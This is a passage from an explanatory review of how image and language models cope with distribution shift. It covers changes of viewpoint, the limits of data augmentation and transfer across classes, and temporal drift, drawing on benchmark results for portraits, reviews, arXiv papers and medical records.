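*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the hardest of these tests for current models. Each of its 1,000 questions has four rendered views of a room. Three show the same scene, and the other shows it after one change, such as a chair turned round or a lamp removed. The model has to pick the changed view.

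| Change to the room | GPT-6 Astra Pro | Best of five other models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 92.1 | 58.4 | 97.0 |
| An object's identity or look changed | 83.2 | 56.4 | 97.0 |
| Room mirrored | 64.4 | 24.8 | 95.0 |
| An object removed | 61.4 | 42.6 | 98.0 |
| An object moved | 27.2 | 16.0 | 71.6 |
| An object turned | 7.2 | 9.5 | 76.0 |
| All questions | 39.7 | 24.2 | 83.3 |

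The other five were GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Many questions include an unchanged view that looks suspicious, for instance because the camera angle hides an object. Models tend to choose that view, so they can do worse than guessing.

In an earlier trial on 100 questions, Cao and colleagues replaced the misleading view with a clear frontal one. GPT-6 Astra Pro then found every swap and every removal, and its score on moved objects rose from below 30 to above 60 per cent. So it can detect a change that one view shows plainly, but has trouble when it must combine evidence from different angles. On another set of 100 questions, baseline accuracy was 24 per cent. Better prompts and automatic three-dimensional reconstruction left it below 50 per cent, and supplying the true camera positions raised it to 61.

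A change of viewpoint causes a smaller loss in a task closer to practical use. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed models the key frames of a robot's task and asked how far along the task was in another picture. GPT-5's average error was 14.6 when that picture came from the same camera as the frames and 20.5 when it came from a different one. For an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the error rose from 16.8 to 30.9. GPT-5 put the pictures of each task in the right order equally well from either camera, so the change of camera mainly hurt its estimates of how much of the task was done.

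Other tests cover changes besides viewpoint. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 kinds of image alteration and compared nine open models on a general test of image understanding. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded alterations at their highest strength. A trainer can foresee this problem, since a flip has a one-line formula. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models on difficult natural photographs and on images with misleading text. Versions of CLIP trained on worst-case noise had an accuracy of 34.2 per cent on ImageNet-A, which was worse than ordinary CLIP. This agrees with older evidence that such training seldom carries over to other kinds of change.

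SigLIP2, the successor to SigLIP, did best on the natural photographs in Jia and colleagues' tests. But *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that it got substantially worse at extreme viewpoints, while CLIP and the DINO family held up better. DINOv3 was generally the strongest model in that evaluation, but at extreme viewpoints it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands.

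### Has scale solved the problem?

Scale has clearly helped models name objects. In Abbas and Deny's tests, networks trained on more data generally lost less accuracy, and Gemini 1.5 Flash later matched people. But data alone do not explain the differences between models. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images, scored 70.1 per cent in Ollikka and colleagues' test, where guessing scores 50. Among the nine open models in Saxena and colleagues' comparison, those with more parameters were not consistently more robust.

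The best evidence that scale has solved the problem is the Gemini result, which comes from 96 rotated images of single objects without backgrounds, with two answers to choose from. This is an easier test than recognising objects in ObjectNet photographs or street scenes.

The low scores of 2026 contradict the broad claim that large models now understand how an object or a room looks from elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra Pro solved 7 per cent of the questions about turned objects, while people solved 76 per cent. The scores do not refute the narrower claim that models can name objects from unfamiliar viewpoints. A person can recognise a kettle from any side without being able to say whether someone has turned it by 60 or 90 degrees, and the same may be true of a model.

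The newest models do better on some other visual puzzles. In *AdaLoop* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 92.6 per cent over 24 tasks, some involving folding or three-dimensional views, and 80.6 per cent on out-of-distribution versions. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6 and 73.0, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3 and 48.7. All three models were less accurate on the out-of-distribution versions, but averages over so many tasks do not isolate the effect of viewpoint.

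Nobody seems to have published a test of these three models at naming objects in unusual poses. Such a test would be easy to run with the method of Ollikka and colleagues, but it would need new three-dimensional objects that have never been online, because a model could score well on the old ones from memory.

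## Why is viewpoint harder to train for than lighting or position?

A single photograph contains nearly everything a program needs to move an object across the picture or tint the light, but it lacks much of what the program would need to show the object from another side. Trainers can therefore easily make copies that vary in position and colour, but to vary viewpoint they must collect the missing views or build a three-dimensional model. This missing information explains much of the difficulty. The rest seems to come from how networks learn, because robustness to a change learned on some objects carries over only partly to others.

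### What a photograph leaves out

Write $x(u, v)$ for the colour of the pixel in column $u$ and row $v$. Moving the picture $a$ columns to the right and $b$ rows down has the formula

$$G(x, (a,b))(u, v) = x(u - a,\; v - b).$$

Changing the colour of the light is about as simple as shifting the image, since multiplying every pixel's red, green and blue values by three numbers, one per colour, approximates it well. In both cases, each pixel of the new image comes from a pixel of the old one, apart from a strip at the edge after a shift.

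Turning the object is different. Imagine two white mugs that look exactly alike from the front, one of which has a red stripe down the back. Photographs of their fronts are identical, so $x_A = x_B$. Suppose that someone has a function $G$ for turning any mug through half a circle. A function gives one output for each input, so

$$x_A = x_B \;\Rightarrow\; G(x_A, 180^\circ) = G(x_B, 180^\circ).$$

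The real back views differ, so $G$ must be wrong about at least one mug. More training data can't fix this, because the input does not determine the back view.

A generator with an extra random input, like Wong and Kolter's, could produce several plausible backs, and one of them might have the stripe. The photograph doesn't show which one is right, so no function can always produce the correct view from it. A plausible back may still be good enough for a classifier that only has to answer "mug", but the generator can produce one only if it has learned what the backs of mugs look like, which takes photographs of backs.

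How much of the new view is missing from the original image depends on how the object turns. A distant camera sees half of a ball's surface. If the ball turns by $\phi$ degrees about an axis at right angles to the line of sight, the share of the visible surface that is new is $\phi/180$. About 6 per cent is new after a turn of 10 degrees, half after a quarter turn, and all of it after a half turn. Rotation in the image plane reveals nothing new at any angle, which is why a formula can compute the rotated image from the original.

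Lighting falls between these cases. Moving a lamp creates new shadows, but most of the surfaces are already in the picture. The experiments below change only the colour of the light, which is the easy kind of lighting change.

### The number of views

If nobody can compute the missing views, someone has to collect them. In steps of 10 degrees, there are 36 values of yaw, 19 of pitch (from −90 to 90) and 36 of roll, which gives

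$$36 \times 19 \times 36 = 24{,}624$$

orientations per object. A few of these are duplicates, because yaw and roll turn the object about the same axis when the pitch is at either extreme. Steps of 10 degrees are not especially fine, since Alcorn and colleagues found that turns of about that size were sometimes enough to make a network mislabel an object.

Roll needs no extra photographs, because a program can rotate the image. That leaves $36 \times 19 = 684$ camera directions to photograph for each object. With 1,000 classes and 50 objects in each, the total is 34 million photographs, against about 1.2 million in the usual ImageNet training set. Those 34 million would cover only one background and one kind of light.

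Training would need far fewer images if robustness to viewpoint carried over from one object to another. A network trained on 50 chairs from every side might then need only a front view of the next chair, or even of a stool. Several groups have tested whether this happens.

### Seven million rendered images

In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) compared changes of viewpoint with other changes to the same objects. They rendered about 7 million images from a public library of three-dimensional models, using 50 objects from each of 54 classes. They varied each object's pose, position and size, the colour of the light, and the background.

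Pose, position, size, lighting colour and background each had a usual value, which the researchers chose arbitrarily and made the most common one in training. About 1.1 million images change one factor from its usual value. They cover 101 evenly spaced values for pose, position, size and lighting colour, and 25 background photographs of places such as cities and homes. Another 3.1 million images change two factors, and 2.7 million change all five. One number controlled the pose, so the test covers a small part of the 24,624 orientations.

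All eleven networks had already been trained on other images. Four designs came in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and one on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million photographs. The other three networks were CLIP, SimCLR and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Ibrahim and colleagues adapted each network to the 54 classes in two ways. In linear evaluation, they kept the network fixed and trained only a new final layer. In fine-tuning, they continued to train the whole network. They then tested on new objects and reported the gap, which is accuracy under the change minus accuracy in the usual setting.

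| Change | Average gap, linear evaluation | Average gap, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | −42.0 | −50.0 |
| Background | −26.2 | −22.1 |
| Size | −22.7 | −20.2 |
| Position | −5.8 | −6.4 |
| Lighting colour | −2.1 | −3.2 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy in the usual setting from 72.3 to 82.7 per cent. Subtracting the pose gaps gives accuracy on unusual poses, which also rose slightly, from 30.2 to 32.7 per cent. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning hurts robustness, but the pose gap widened by 8 points only because the networks improved much more on usual poses. The gaps for background and size shrank.

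After fine-tuning, every network had a pose gap between 46 and 56 points, whatever its design or training method. More training images helped a little. Across the four designs trained once on ImageNet and once on the collection about twelve times larger, the average gap was 50.4 points with ImageNet and 47.7 with the larger collection.

CLIP can also label images with no training on the 54 classes, by comparing each image with a phrase such as "a photo of a chair". Scores were only about 30 per cent even in the usual setting. When the pose varied, the original CLIP, trained on 400 million images, scored 16.0 per cent, and a version trained on 2 billion images scored 15.9 per cent.

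### Training on some of the objects

These results come from networks that adapted to the 54 classes without examples of the changes. Ibrahim and colleagues then added such examples to the training data. When every training object varied, the gaps closed only if a large share of the images were varied, and for pose and size a considerable gap remained even when half were.

They then let only some of the objects vary and showed the rest in the usual setting. Averaging their published accuracies over the eleven fine-tuned networks gives the following percentages on new objects that vary in pose, position or lighting colour:

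| Training objects that varied | Pose | Position | Lighting colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| 5 per cent | 35.5 | 45.3 | 48.4 |
| 50 per cent | 63.8 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 95 per cent | 68.7 | 79.7 | 80.4 |

(One network's result is missing from the figure for lighting colour at 50 per cent.)

When only a few objects varied, accuracy fell sharply on position and lighting colour, which the networks had handled well before. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as overfitting, meaning that the networks fitted the particular varied objects and not the change itself. Accuracy on position rose back above its starting value when 75 per cent of the objects varied, but accuracy on lighting colour recovered only when nearly all of them did. For pose, varied objects helped from the start, because there was so much room to improve. But even when 95 per cent of the objects varied,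 accuracy on pose was 11 points lower than accuracy on position.

The accuracy gap between usual and changed poses shrank from about 51 points to 4 as the share of varied objects rose from 5 to 95 per cent. About 13 points of that reduction came from a fall in accuracy on the usual pose, from 86.2 to 72.8 per cent. Those figures are also rough, as the single-run values are all multiples of 1/54, which suggests that each run tested the usual setting on only 54 images.

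Training on one kind of change also helped slightly with the others, by 1 to 3 points on average when half the objects varied. Pose gained least from this, but it improved most when all five kinds of change were included together in training.

### Training on half of the classes

In the hardest test, 27 of the 54 classes were chosen at random, and only half of the objects in those classes varied during training. After fine-tuning, models scored lower under the change on classes that had never varied than on those that had, by an average of 50.0 points across the five kinds of change. The gap was largest for pose, at 60.3 points, followed by lighting colour (49.7), size (47.9), background (46.2) and position (45.9).

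Ibrahim and colleagues point out that 50 points is more than double the average gap for networks trained with no variation. But the 50-point gap is between two groups of classes, while the average gap is between two settings of the same objects.

Only classes very similar to a varied class did much better, and the least similar classes did worst. The researchers judged similarity by the classes' names, using a language tool that places words with similar uses close together. Objects whose names are used in similar ways may not have similar shapes, so the test is weak evidence about whether training on chairs can prepare a network for stools because the two look alike.

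The result for lighting colour is hard to explain by geometry. These networks had lost only 3 points under changes of lighting colour when training contained none, and a coloured lamp hides nothing. The choice of training images suggests a better explanation. Every training image in unusual light belonged to one of the 27 varied classes. If $c$ is any of the other classes, then in the training data

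$$P(\text{class } c \mid \text{unusual light}) = 0.$$

A network can therefore lower its training loss by ruling out class $c$ whenever the light is unusual. This correlation is spurious. Every class appears in unusual light in the test images, so the rule makes the network misclassify every such image of class $c$.

Zaidi, Boix and colleagues found direct signs of this earlier, in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (2020). They altered the training images of only some categories. When those categories were few, the network classified altered images of them with close to 100 per cent accuracy, but it mostly labelled altered images from the other categories as one of those few. Ibrahim and colleagues do not report which wrong labels their networks gave, so the same explanation is likely for their result but not confirmed.

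### Which changes carry over between categories

Zaidi and colleagues compared 12 image alterations that a short program can make. Two changed the colours, five applied filters such as blurring, two added noise, and three were geometric: a quarter turn, a half turn, and squeezing the image to half its width. They trained a modified AlexNet to recognise 388 people from photographs of their faces, and altered the photographs of a growing number of those people.

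After training on colour-altered photographs of just a few people, the network was also robust to colour changes in photographs of the others. For blurring and the other filters, robustness extended well to the other people only once many people's photographs had been altered. For the two rotations, accuracy on the other people rose by only a few percentage points. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that rotation rearranges the parts of an image over long distances, and that networks of this type handle such changes poorly.

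Robustness to quarter turns of a flat image hardly carried over between categories, even though a quarter turn neither reveals nor hides any part of the object. This weakens the purely geometric account. The poor carryover does no harm in practice for quarter turns, because the trainer can rotate every image in every category. No similar function can produce a new viewpoint from an image, so trainers have to rely on robustness carrying over from objects they have photographed from all sides. This works badly for changes that rearrange the image.

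Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, found weak transfer even for simple changes. They used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and removed images until the largest class had 4,828 examples and the smallest had 5. Every remaining character received one random alteration, which was a rotation in one version of the data, a change of background brightness in another, and thicker or thinner strokes in the last. To measure how far a classifier's answers depend on the alteration, they used

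$$\mathrm{eKLD} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim T(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{P}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\hat{P}(\cdot \mid x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $x'$ is an altered copy of the character $x$, $T$ is the distribution of alterations, $\hat{P}$ gives the probabilities the classifier assigns to the classes, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A score of 0 means the alteration never changes the classifier's probabilities.

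Smaller classes scored worse on all three alterations, although every class underwent the same kind of change. Showing the small classes more often during training reduced the problem but did not remove it, because repetition adds no new rotations. The pattern also remained when every class had the same number of original characters and the small classes lacked only variety.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a generator on the whole collection, without class labels, and used it to alter images from the small classes. This made the classifiers more robust on those classes. They did this for brightness and stroke thickness but not for rotation, because they knew of no successful attempt to train a generator of that type to rotate images.

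### Unseen combinations of object and viewpoint

*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) provides more encouraging evidence. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a type of image network that includes ResNet.) The paper tests whether a network trained on one car from the front and another from the side can recognise the first car from the side. One of its datasets has rendered street scenes with five car models seen from five 18-degree ranges of angle, which makes 25 combinations. Another has photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable.

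The researchers held out some combinations of car and angle for testing, with each car and each angle appearing in exactly one of them. They trained networks on a growing number of the other combinations while keeping the total number of images fixed. As the number of combinations grew, the networks saw fewer images of each, and their accuracy fell slightly on familiar combinations but rose substantially on the held-out ones.

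Accuracy rose even when Madan and colleagues started with the combinations nearest to the held-out ones and then added increasingly distant ones. This suggests that the gain did not come only from bringing the training angles closer to the test angles. Accuracy also rose on views from side to back when training had covered only front to side.

These results don't contradict those of Ibrahim and colleagues, because the training data differ. In the grid of cars, every angle occurs with several cars and every car with several angles, so a network can't identify the car from the angle alone. In the test with half of the classes, an unusual pose always meant one of 27 classes. With a fixed number of photographs, it therefore seems better to cover many combinations of object and view than to photograph a few classes from every side. The evidence for this comes from small networks that were not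 pretrained and were trained on few categories.

Madan and colleagues also looked at single units inside the networks. They gave each unit that responds mainly to one car a score

$$\Gamma = \sqrt{S\,I}, \qquad S = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}).$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the unit's average response to its preferred car, $\bar{a}$ is its average response to the others, and $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its strongest and weakest responses to the preferred car over all angles. For example, a unit whose response to a Ford Thunderbird averages 0.9 and ranges from 0.8 to 1.0, and whose response to other cars averages 0.1, has $S = 0.8$, $I = 0.8$ and $\Gamma = 0.8$. Networks with higher scores did better on unseen combinations.

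The scores were highest when one network named the car and a separate network estimated the angle. A single network for both tasks did much worse on unseen combinations, even when it had eight times as many units. It has to keep information about the angle to estimate it, but ignore that information to name the car.

### Which new orientations a network can handle

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test of the geometric explanation in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, which they have since revised. They trained networks to tell 50 individual objects apart, for example 50 different aeroplanes. The networks saw between 10 and 40 of the aeroplanes in all orientations. They saw the rest only in a narrow band of orientations, with a full turn about one axis and small tilts about the others. The researchers then tested whether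 a network could name these remaining aeroplanes in orientations outside that band, where guessing would score 2 per cent.

Accuracy was well above chance for small turns away from the known band and for rotations in the image plane, and it improved as more aeroplanes appeared in all orientations. For the other orientations, accuracy stayed at or below chance.

Cooper and colleagues predicted this pattern with a simple model. Any two orientations differ by a single turn of some angle $\phi$ about some axis $\hat{e}$. For a new orientation $\theta$ and the set $\Omega$ of known ones, they calculated

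$$A(\theta) = \max_{\theta_s \in \Omega}\Big(1 - \frac{\phi}{\pi}\Big), \qquad E(\theta) = \max_{\theta_s \in \Omega}\big|c^{\top}\hat{e}\big|,$$

where $c$ is the direction of the camera's line of sight. $A$ is close to 1 when the new orientation is only a small turn from a known one. $E$ is close to 1 when the turn is about the line of sight, so that the new view looks like a known view rotated on the page. With further terms for similar outlines, the model's predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with the networks' accuracy in every experiment. The gain from adding more fully seen aeroplanes came mainly from rotations in the image plane.

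These are the turns that reveal little or no new surface, as one would expect from the mug argument. The exception is a turn that reveals new surface but leaves the outline nearly the same. A network trained on an aeroplane only from the front could also recognise it from behind.

Cooper and colleagues suspect that networks fail on the other orientations because parts of the object hide one another, but they did not test this. Their task is also harder than naming an object's class. To tell one aeroplane from 49 others by its tail, a network may need details that no training image of that aeroplane shows, as with the two mugs. The networks were small and trained with labels, so larger ones could do better. Pretraining on ImageNet did not change the pattern.

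### How well the geometric explanation holds up

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that data augmentation explains the order of the gaps. Shifting an image or its colours closely imitates a change of position or lighting colour, so a network can become robust to these through ordinary augmentation. Changes of pose, background and size require changes to the object in three dimensions. They did not test this hypothesis by training the same network with and without such augmentation.

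Background fits the hypothesis badly, although it has the next largest gap after pose under both methods. A new background reveals no hidden side of the object, so a program only has to identify the object's pixels and paste them onto another photograph. Changing the object's size against a fixed background also requires identifying its pixels. Both changes are harder to make than a shift, but they are possible, unlike showing the unseen back of a mug.

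The networks also differed much more on background than on pose. After fine-tuning, background gaps ranged from 9.8 points for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k to 44.7 for MAE. Pose gaps all fell between 46 and 56 points, which suggests that no network's earlier training had prepared it for changes of pose. Large gaps for background and pose therefore probably have different causes.

Recent work on robot control found the same order as Ibrahim and colleagues. *VIGOR* (2026) trains programs to carry out simulated control tasks from camera images, and makes them more robust to changes of lighting and colour, moving backgrounds and a camera that shifts sideways. When the camera rotated to a new viewpoint, performance dropped sharply for *VIGOR* and every method compared with it. Training had included no rotated views, so the result shows that robustness to the other changes did not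 extend to viewpoint, but not how much rotated training views would have helped.

The difficulty also depends on the object. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* tests whether networks can match parts of a scene between photographs taken from different angles. Durians and broccoli were among the classes with the best results, and the paper links one class's poor results to its extremely thin structure. A durian looks much the same from every side, but a thin object can almost vanish when it turns edge-on.

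Much of the pose gap could also come from a shortage of varied photographs. People usually photograph objects upright and from the front or side, so networks train on far fewer unusual views than unusual positions or colours. *Every9D-22M* (2026), a large collection of real objects labelled with their position, orientation and size, finds a strong viewpoint bias in existing datasets. On its test images, the best existing general-purpose model estimated orientation to within 30 degrees for only 23.8 per cent of objects, or 47.4 per cent when the scoring allowed for symmetrical objects. When models were tested on datasets they had not trained on, those trained on the new collection estimated orientation most accurately.

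This supports the view that wider coverage helps, though it concerns estimating objects' orientation, not naming them. Geometry still makes the shortage hard to fix, because editing the old photographs cannot produce the missing views. *Every9D-22M* also found that models trained on a wider range of viewpoints did considerably worse on ImageNet3D, a test whose photographs mostly show objects from the usual angles. A model scores higher on such a test if it assumes that every object is in its usual pose, so training that makes it better at unusual views can lower its score.

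## How does accuracy change as data move past the training period?

Accuracy usually falls as data move past the training period, by almost nothing in some cases and by more than 15 percentage points in others. Some models do better on later data, because a later year can be easier. Temporal drift, the distribution shift that comes with time, can also change the correct answer, whereas a new view of an object leaves its label the same.

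### Three kinds of drift

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its correct label. The probability of meeting the two together can be split in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

Researchers name a drift after the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, the input distribution $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. In school portraits, for example, fashions change, but the correct label for a picture of a boy in 1950s clothes is the same in any decade.

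In label shift, the mix of labels, $P(y)$, changes. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, trained models on an American insurer's records to predict events in a patient's next three months. The share of patients who had a colonoscopy, one of these events, fell from 1.2 to 0.8 per cent in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, which means that $P(y \mid x)$ changes too. Ji and colleagues found a case in 2019, around the time when Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, stopped paying for inpatient consultations. Among patients with congestive heart failure, the share who had one fell from 7.5 to 1.8 per cent. A patient with the same medical record had become much less likely to have a consultation.

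Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, point out that these changes rarely occur alone. A change in the mix of labels, for instance, usually changes the best answer for a given input as well. Suppose a symptom appears in 80 per cent of people with a disease and 10 per cent of people without it. If 1 per cent of patients have the disease, the chance that a patient with the symptom has it is

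$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 7.5\%.$$

If the disease spreads to 5 per cent of patients, a patient with the same symptom has a 30 per cent chance of having it. The disease causes the symptom as often as before, but a doctor or a program should now answer differently.

### When the old answer becomes the mistake

A classifier should keep its answer when the viewpoint changes, because a chair seen from below is still a chair. Under concept drift, however, the correct answer for the same input changes, so a model that keeps its old answer becomes wrong.

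Medical conclusions can change over time. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 16,501 questions from Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a medical question. Reviewers had revisited 1,535 of these questions at least once and changed their verdict on 512. In 2011, for example, they found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little.

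Eight language models released between 2023 and early 2025 gave the outdated verdict on 32 to 41 per cent of the medical questions whose verdicts had changed. Random guessing would do so a third of the time, because there were only three possible verdicts (supported, refuted and not enough information). Six of the eight models matched the outdated verdicts better than the current ones, but by less than 5 points on a 100-point scale. This is weak evidence that models retain outdated medical knowledge.

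Models also have trouble applying updated information when it is given to them. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models old clinical recommendations together with evidence from the updated guidelines, covering 1,709 revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14, recognised the revision in 98.0 per cent of cases but applied it fully in only 77.9 per cent.

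Qwen3-4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues examined most closely, failed to fully apply 41.5 per cent of the revised recommendations, but only 5.9 per cent of its answers kept outdated content. Common faults were omitting a condition and giving the wrong strength of recommendation. Another language model graded the answers, and two clinicians assessed a sample of 300.

### The temporal drift matrix

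To measure drift over a long period, Holzinger and Colletti train the same kind of model many times, each time on all the data up to a later cutoff, and test every version on every period. The results form a temporal drift matrix,

$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{perf}(f_i, D_j),$$

where $f_i$ is the model trained on everything up to the end of period $i$, $D_j$ is the data from period $j$, and perf is accuracy or some other score. An invented example with three decades shows how to read it:

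| Trained up to the end of | Tested on 1970s | Tested on 1980s | Tested on 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 94 | 86 | 76 |
| 1980s | 93 | 92 | 84 |
| 1990s | 92 | 91 | 90 |

The diagonal cells (94, 92 and 90) give each model's accuracy on new examples from the latest decade in its training data. Their average, 92, is the in-distribution score. The cells to the right of the diagonal (86, 76 and 84) give accuracy on later decades and average 82. The decay is the difference between the two averages, here 10 points. The cells to the left show whether a model still handles older data.

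### Portraits from 1905 to 2013

Holzinger and Colletti applied this method to Yearbook, a collection of 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors. The task was to tell male from female portraits, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. They reduced the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, grouped them by year into 104 sets, and compared 21 networks.

Twelve of the networks were trained only on the portraits. They came from four families, each in three sizes: multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), convolutional networks (CNNs), ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs). MLPs have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The other nine networks had already been trained on other images, and Holzinger and Colletti kept them frozen and trained only a new final layer.

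| Network | Parameters | Training period | Later years | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-L | 2.1 million | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 |
| CNN-M | 542,000 | 92.3 | 78.4 | 13.9 |
| CNN-S | 94,000 | 87.0 | 74.7 | 12.3 |
| MLP-L | 2.1 million | 84.9 | 72.7 | 12.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen) | 49.5 million | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 |
| ViT-L | 2.2 million | 68.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 |
| DINOv3-S (frozen) | 21.6 million | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 |
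| MLP-S | 98,000 | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 |

(The column for the training period is the sum of the two to its right.)

The networks that were most accurate in their own period lost the most accuracy on later data. Holzinger and Colletti's explanation is that a CNN learns small local details that separate the classes very well in the training years but may be the first to change with fashion. They also mapped which pixels most affected the networks' answers. When the training data ran to 1970 instead of 1950, the CNN's map narrowed to two bright spots at the eyes, while the MLP's covered the whole picture, including the background.

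The decay score makes the accurate networks look worse than they are, because a network that starts near 50 per cent, the accuracy of guessing, has little accuracy to lose. CNN-L lost the second most accuracy of the eight networks in the table but was still the most accurate on later years, while DINOv3-S had the lowest accuracy on later years of all 21 networks. CNN-L started 42.7 points above guessing and lost 32 per cent of that margin, compared with 37 per cent for MLP-S and half for DINOv3-S.

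Holzinger and Colletti also did not match the model families in size, which complicates the comparison. The smallest MLP, CNN and ResNet decayed less than the larger versions, and among networks of about 2 million parameters, the MLP and the CNN differed in decay by only 1.5 points. The scores are averages over five random starting points, without significance tests, and the researchers advise against reading much into small differences in rank. Their explanation about local details fits the maps, but they did not test it by removing those details.

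### Reviews and scientific papers

The same study used two collections of text. The researchers converted the words in both into numbers with RoBERTa, a pretrained language network, and trained smaller networks on those numbers.

Models predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 from the text. They were scored by average squared error, computed separately for each rating so that the many five-star reviews did not dominate. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, were among the best in their training period, but their error then grew the fastest, by 0.106 to 0.128. The error of the simplest networks, which average the words and ignore their order, grew by 0.075 to 0.089.

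The networks that fit best generally decayed most, but this only partly reversed the ranking by error on later reviews. When networks were trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, the error of the recurrent network BiGRU-S rose from 0.790 to 1.073 on later reviews, while that of the largest order-free network rose from 0.836 to 0.972. Averaged over all cutoffs, however, BiGRU-S had a lower error on later reviews (0.797) than any order-free network (0.834 at best).

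The other task was to sort papers on arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, into seven subjects, using titles and abstracts from 2000 to 2025. Models were scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random paper from a subject above a random paper from outside it, averaged over the subjects. All the families trained on the papers scored between about 97 and 98 per cent in the training period and lost about 3 points on later years. Two frozen language networks lost more, 6.5 points for DeBERTa-v3 and 7.3 for ELECTRA. DeBERTa-v3 had been the steadiest model on the Amazon reviews, so a network that is stable on one kind of text may not be on another.

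Holzinger and Colletti suggest that drift did little harm here because RoBERTa already represented the subject of a paper well. Using RoBERTa also weakens the test, because it dates from 2019, so a classifier "trained up to 2000" depended on a network that had learned from much later text.

### An older model or harder data?

An average over all cutoffs can hide large differences between them. These are the Yearbook results for CNN-L at four cutoffs:

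| Trained up to | Accuracy on that year | Accuracy on later years | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 50.0 | 45.4 | 4.6 |
| 1944 | 97.1 | 80.2 | 16.8 |
| 1978 | 85.9 | 91.4 | −5.4 |
| 2012 | 93.2 | 98.2 | −5.0 |

The network trained on portraits up to 1978 did better on later portraits than on those from 1978 itself. Most of the other networks show the same pattern at that cutoff, which suggests that the 1978 portraits were harder than later ones. The network trained on 1905 alone had only a handful of training pictures and did no better than chance. Such early networks count heavily in the decay score because they are tested on the most later years. Networks whose training data end within the first 26 years supply a quarter of the diagonal cells but 44 per cent of the cells for later years. Some of the average decay therefore comes from a shortage of early portraits.

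Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, propose comparing the old model with one trained on the later period. If $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy on period $\tau$ of a model trained on period $t$, the drop splits into two parts:

$$A(t,t) - A(t,\tau) = \big[A(t,t) - A(\tau,\tau)\big] + \big[A(\tau,\tau) - A(t,\tau)\big].$$

The left-hand bracket is the change in accuracy due to the difficulty of the data, and the right-hand one is the accuracy lost by using an old model. In the invented matrix, the model trained up to the 1970s fell 18 points, from 94 to 76, by the 1990s. A model trained up to the 1990s scored 90 on that decade, so 4 of the 18 points came from harder data and 14 from the model's age. Iovine and colleagues compare the two models with the ratio $A(t,\tau)/A(\tau,\tau)$, which is 76/90, or 84 per cent, here.

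In a test on Yearbook, a set of portraits included in the Wild-Time collection of dated benchmarks, the accuracy of a model trained around 1970 fell from about 99 per cent in its own period to about 77 per cent over the following years. That was about 90 per cent of the accuracy that retrained models reached on those years, so the retrained models scored roughly 86 per cent. By that estimate, about 13 of the 22 points lost came from harder portraits and 9 from the age of the model.

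Comparing an old model with a retrained one requires correctly labelled data from the later period, so nobody can do it when the old model is released. The retrained model may also do badly because its year has few examples, which would make the old model look better than it is.

### Insurance and hospital records

Ji and colleagues used the same kind of comparison on the insurance records. They combined 242 outcomes, such as diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results, with the years from 2015 to 2020 to get 1,010 prediction tasks. For each task they trained one model on data from that year and another on data from the year before, and tested both on data from that year. They counted a drift only if the model trained on the newer data was clearly better.

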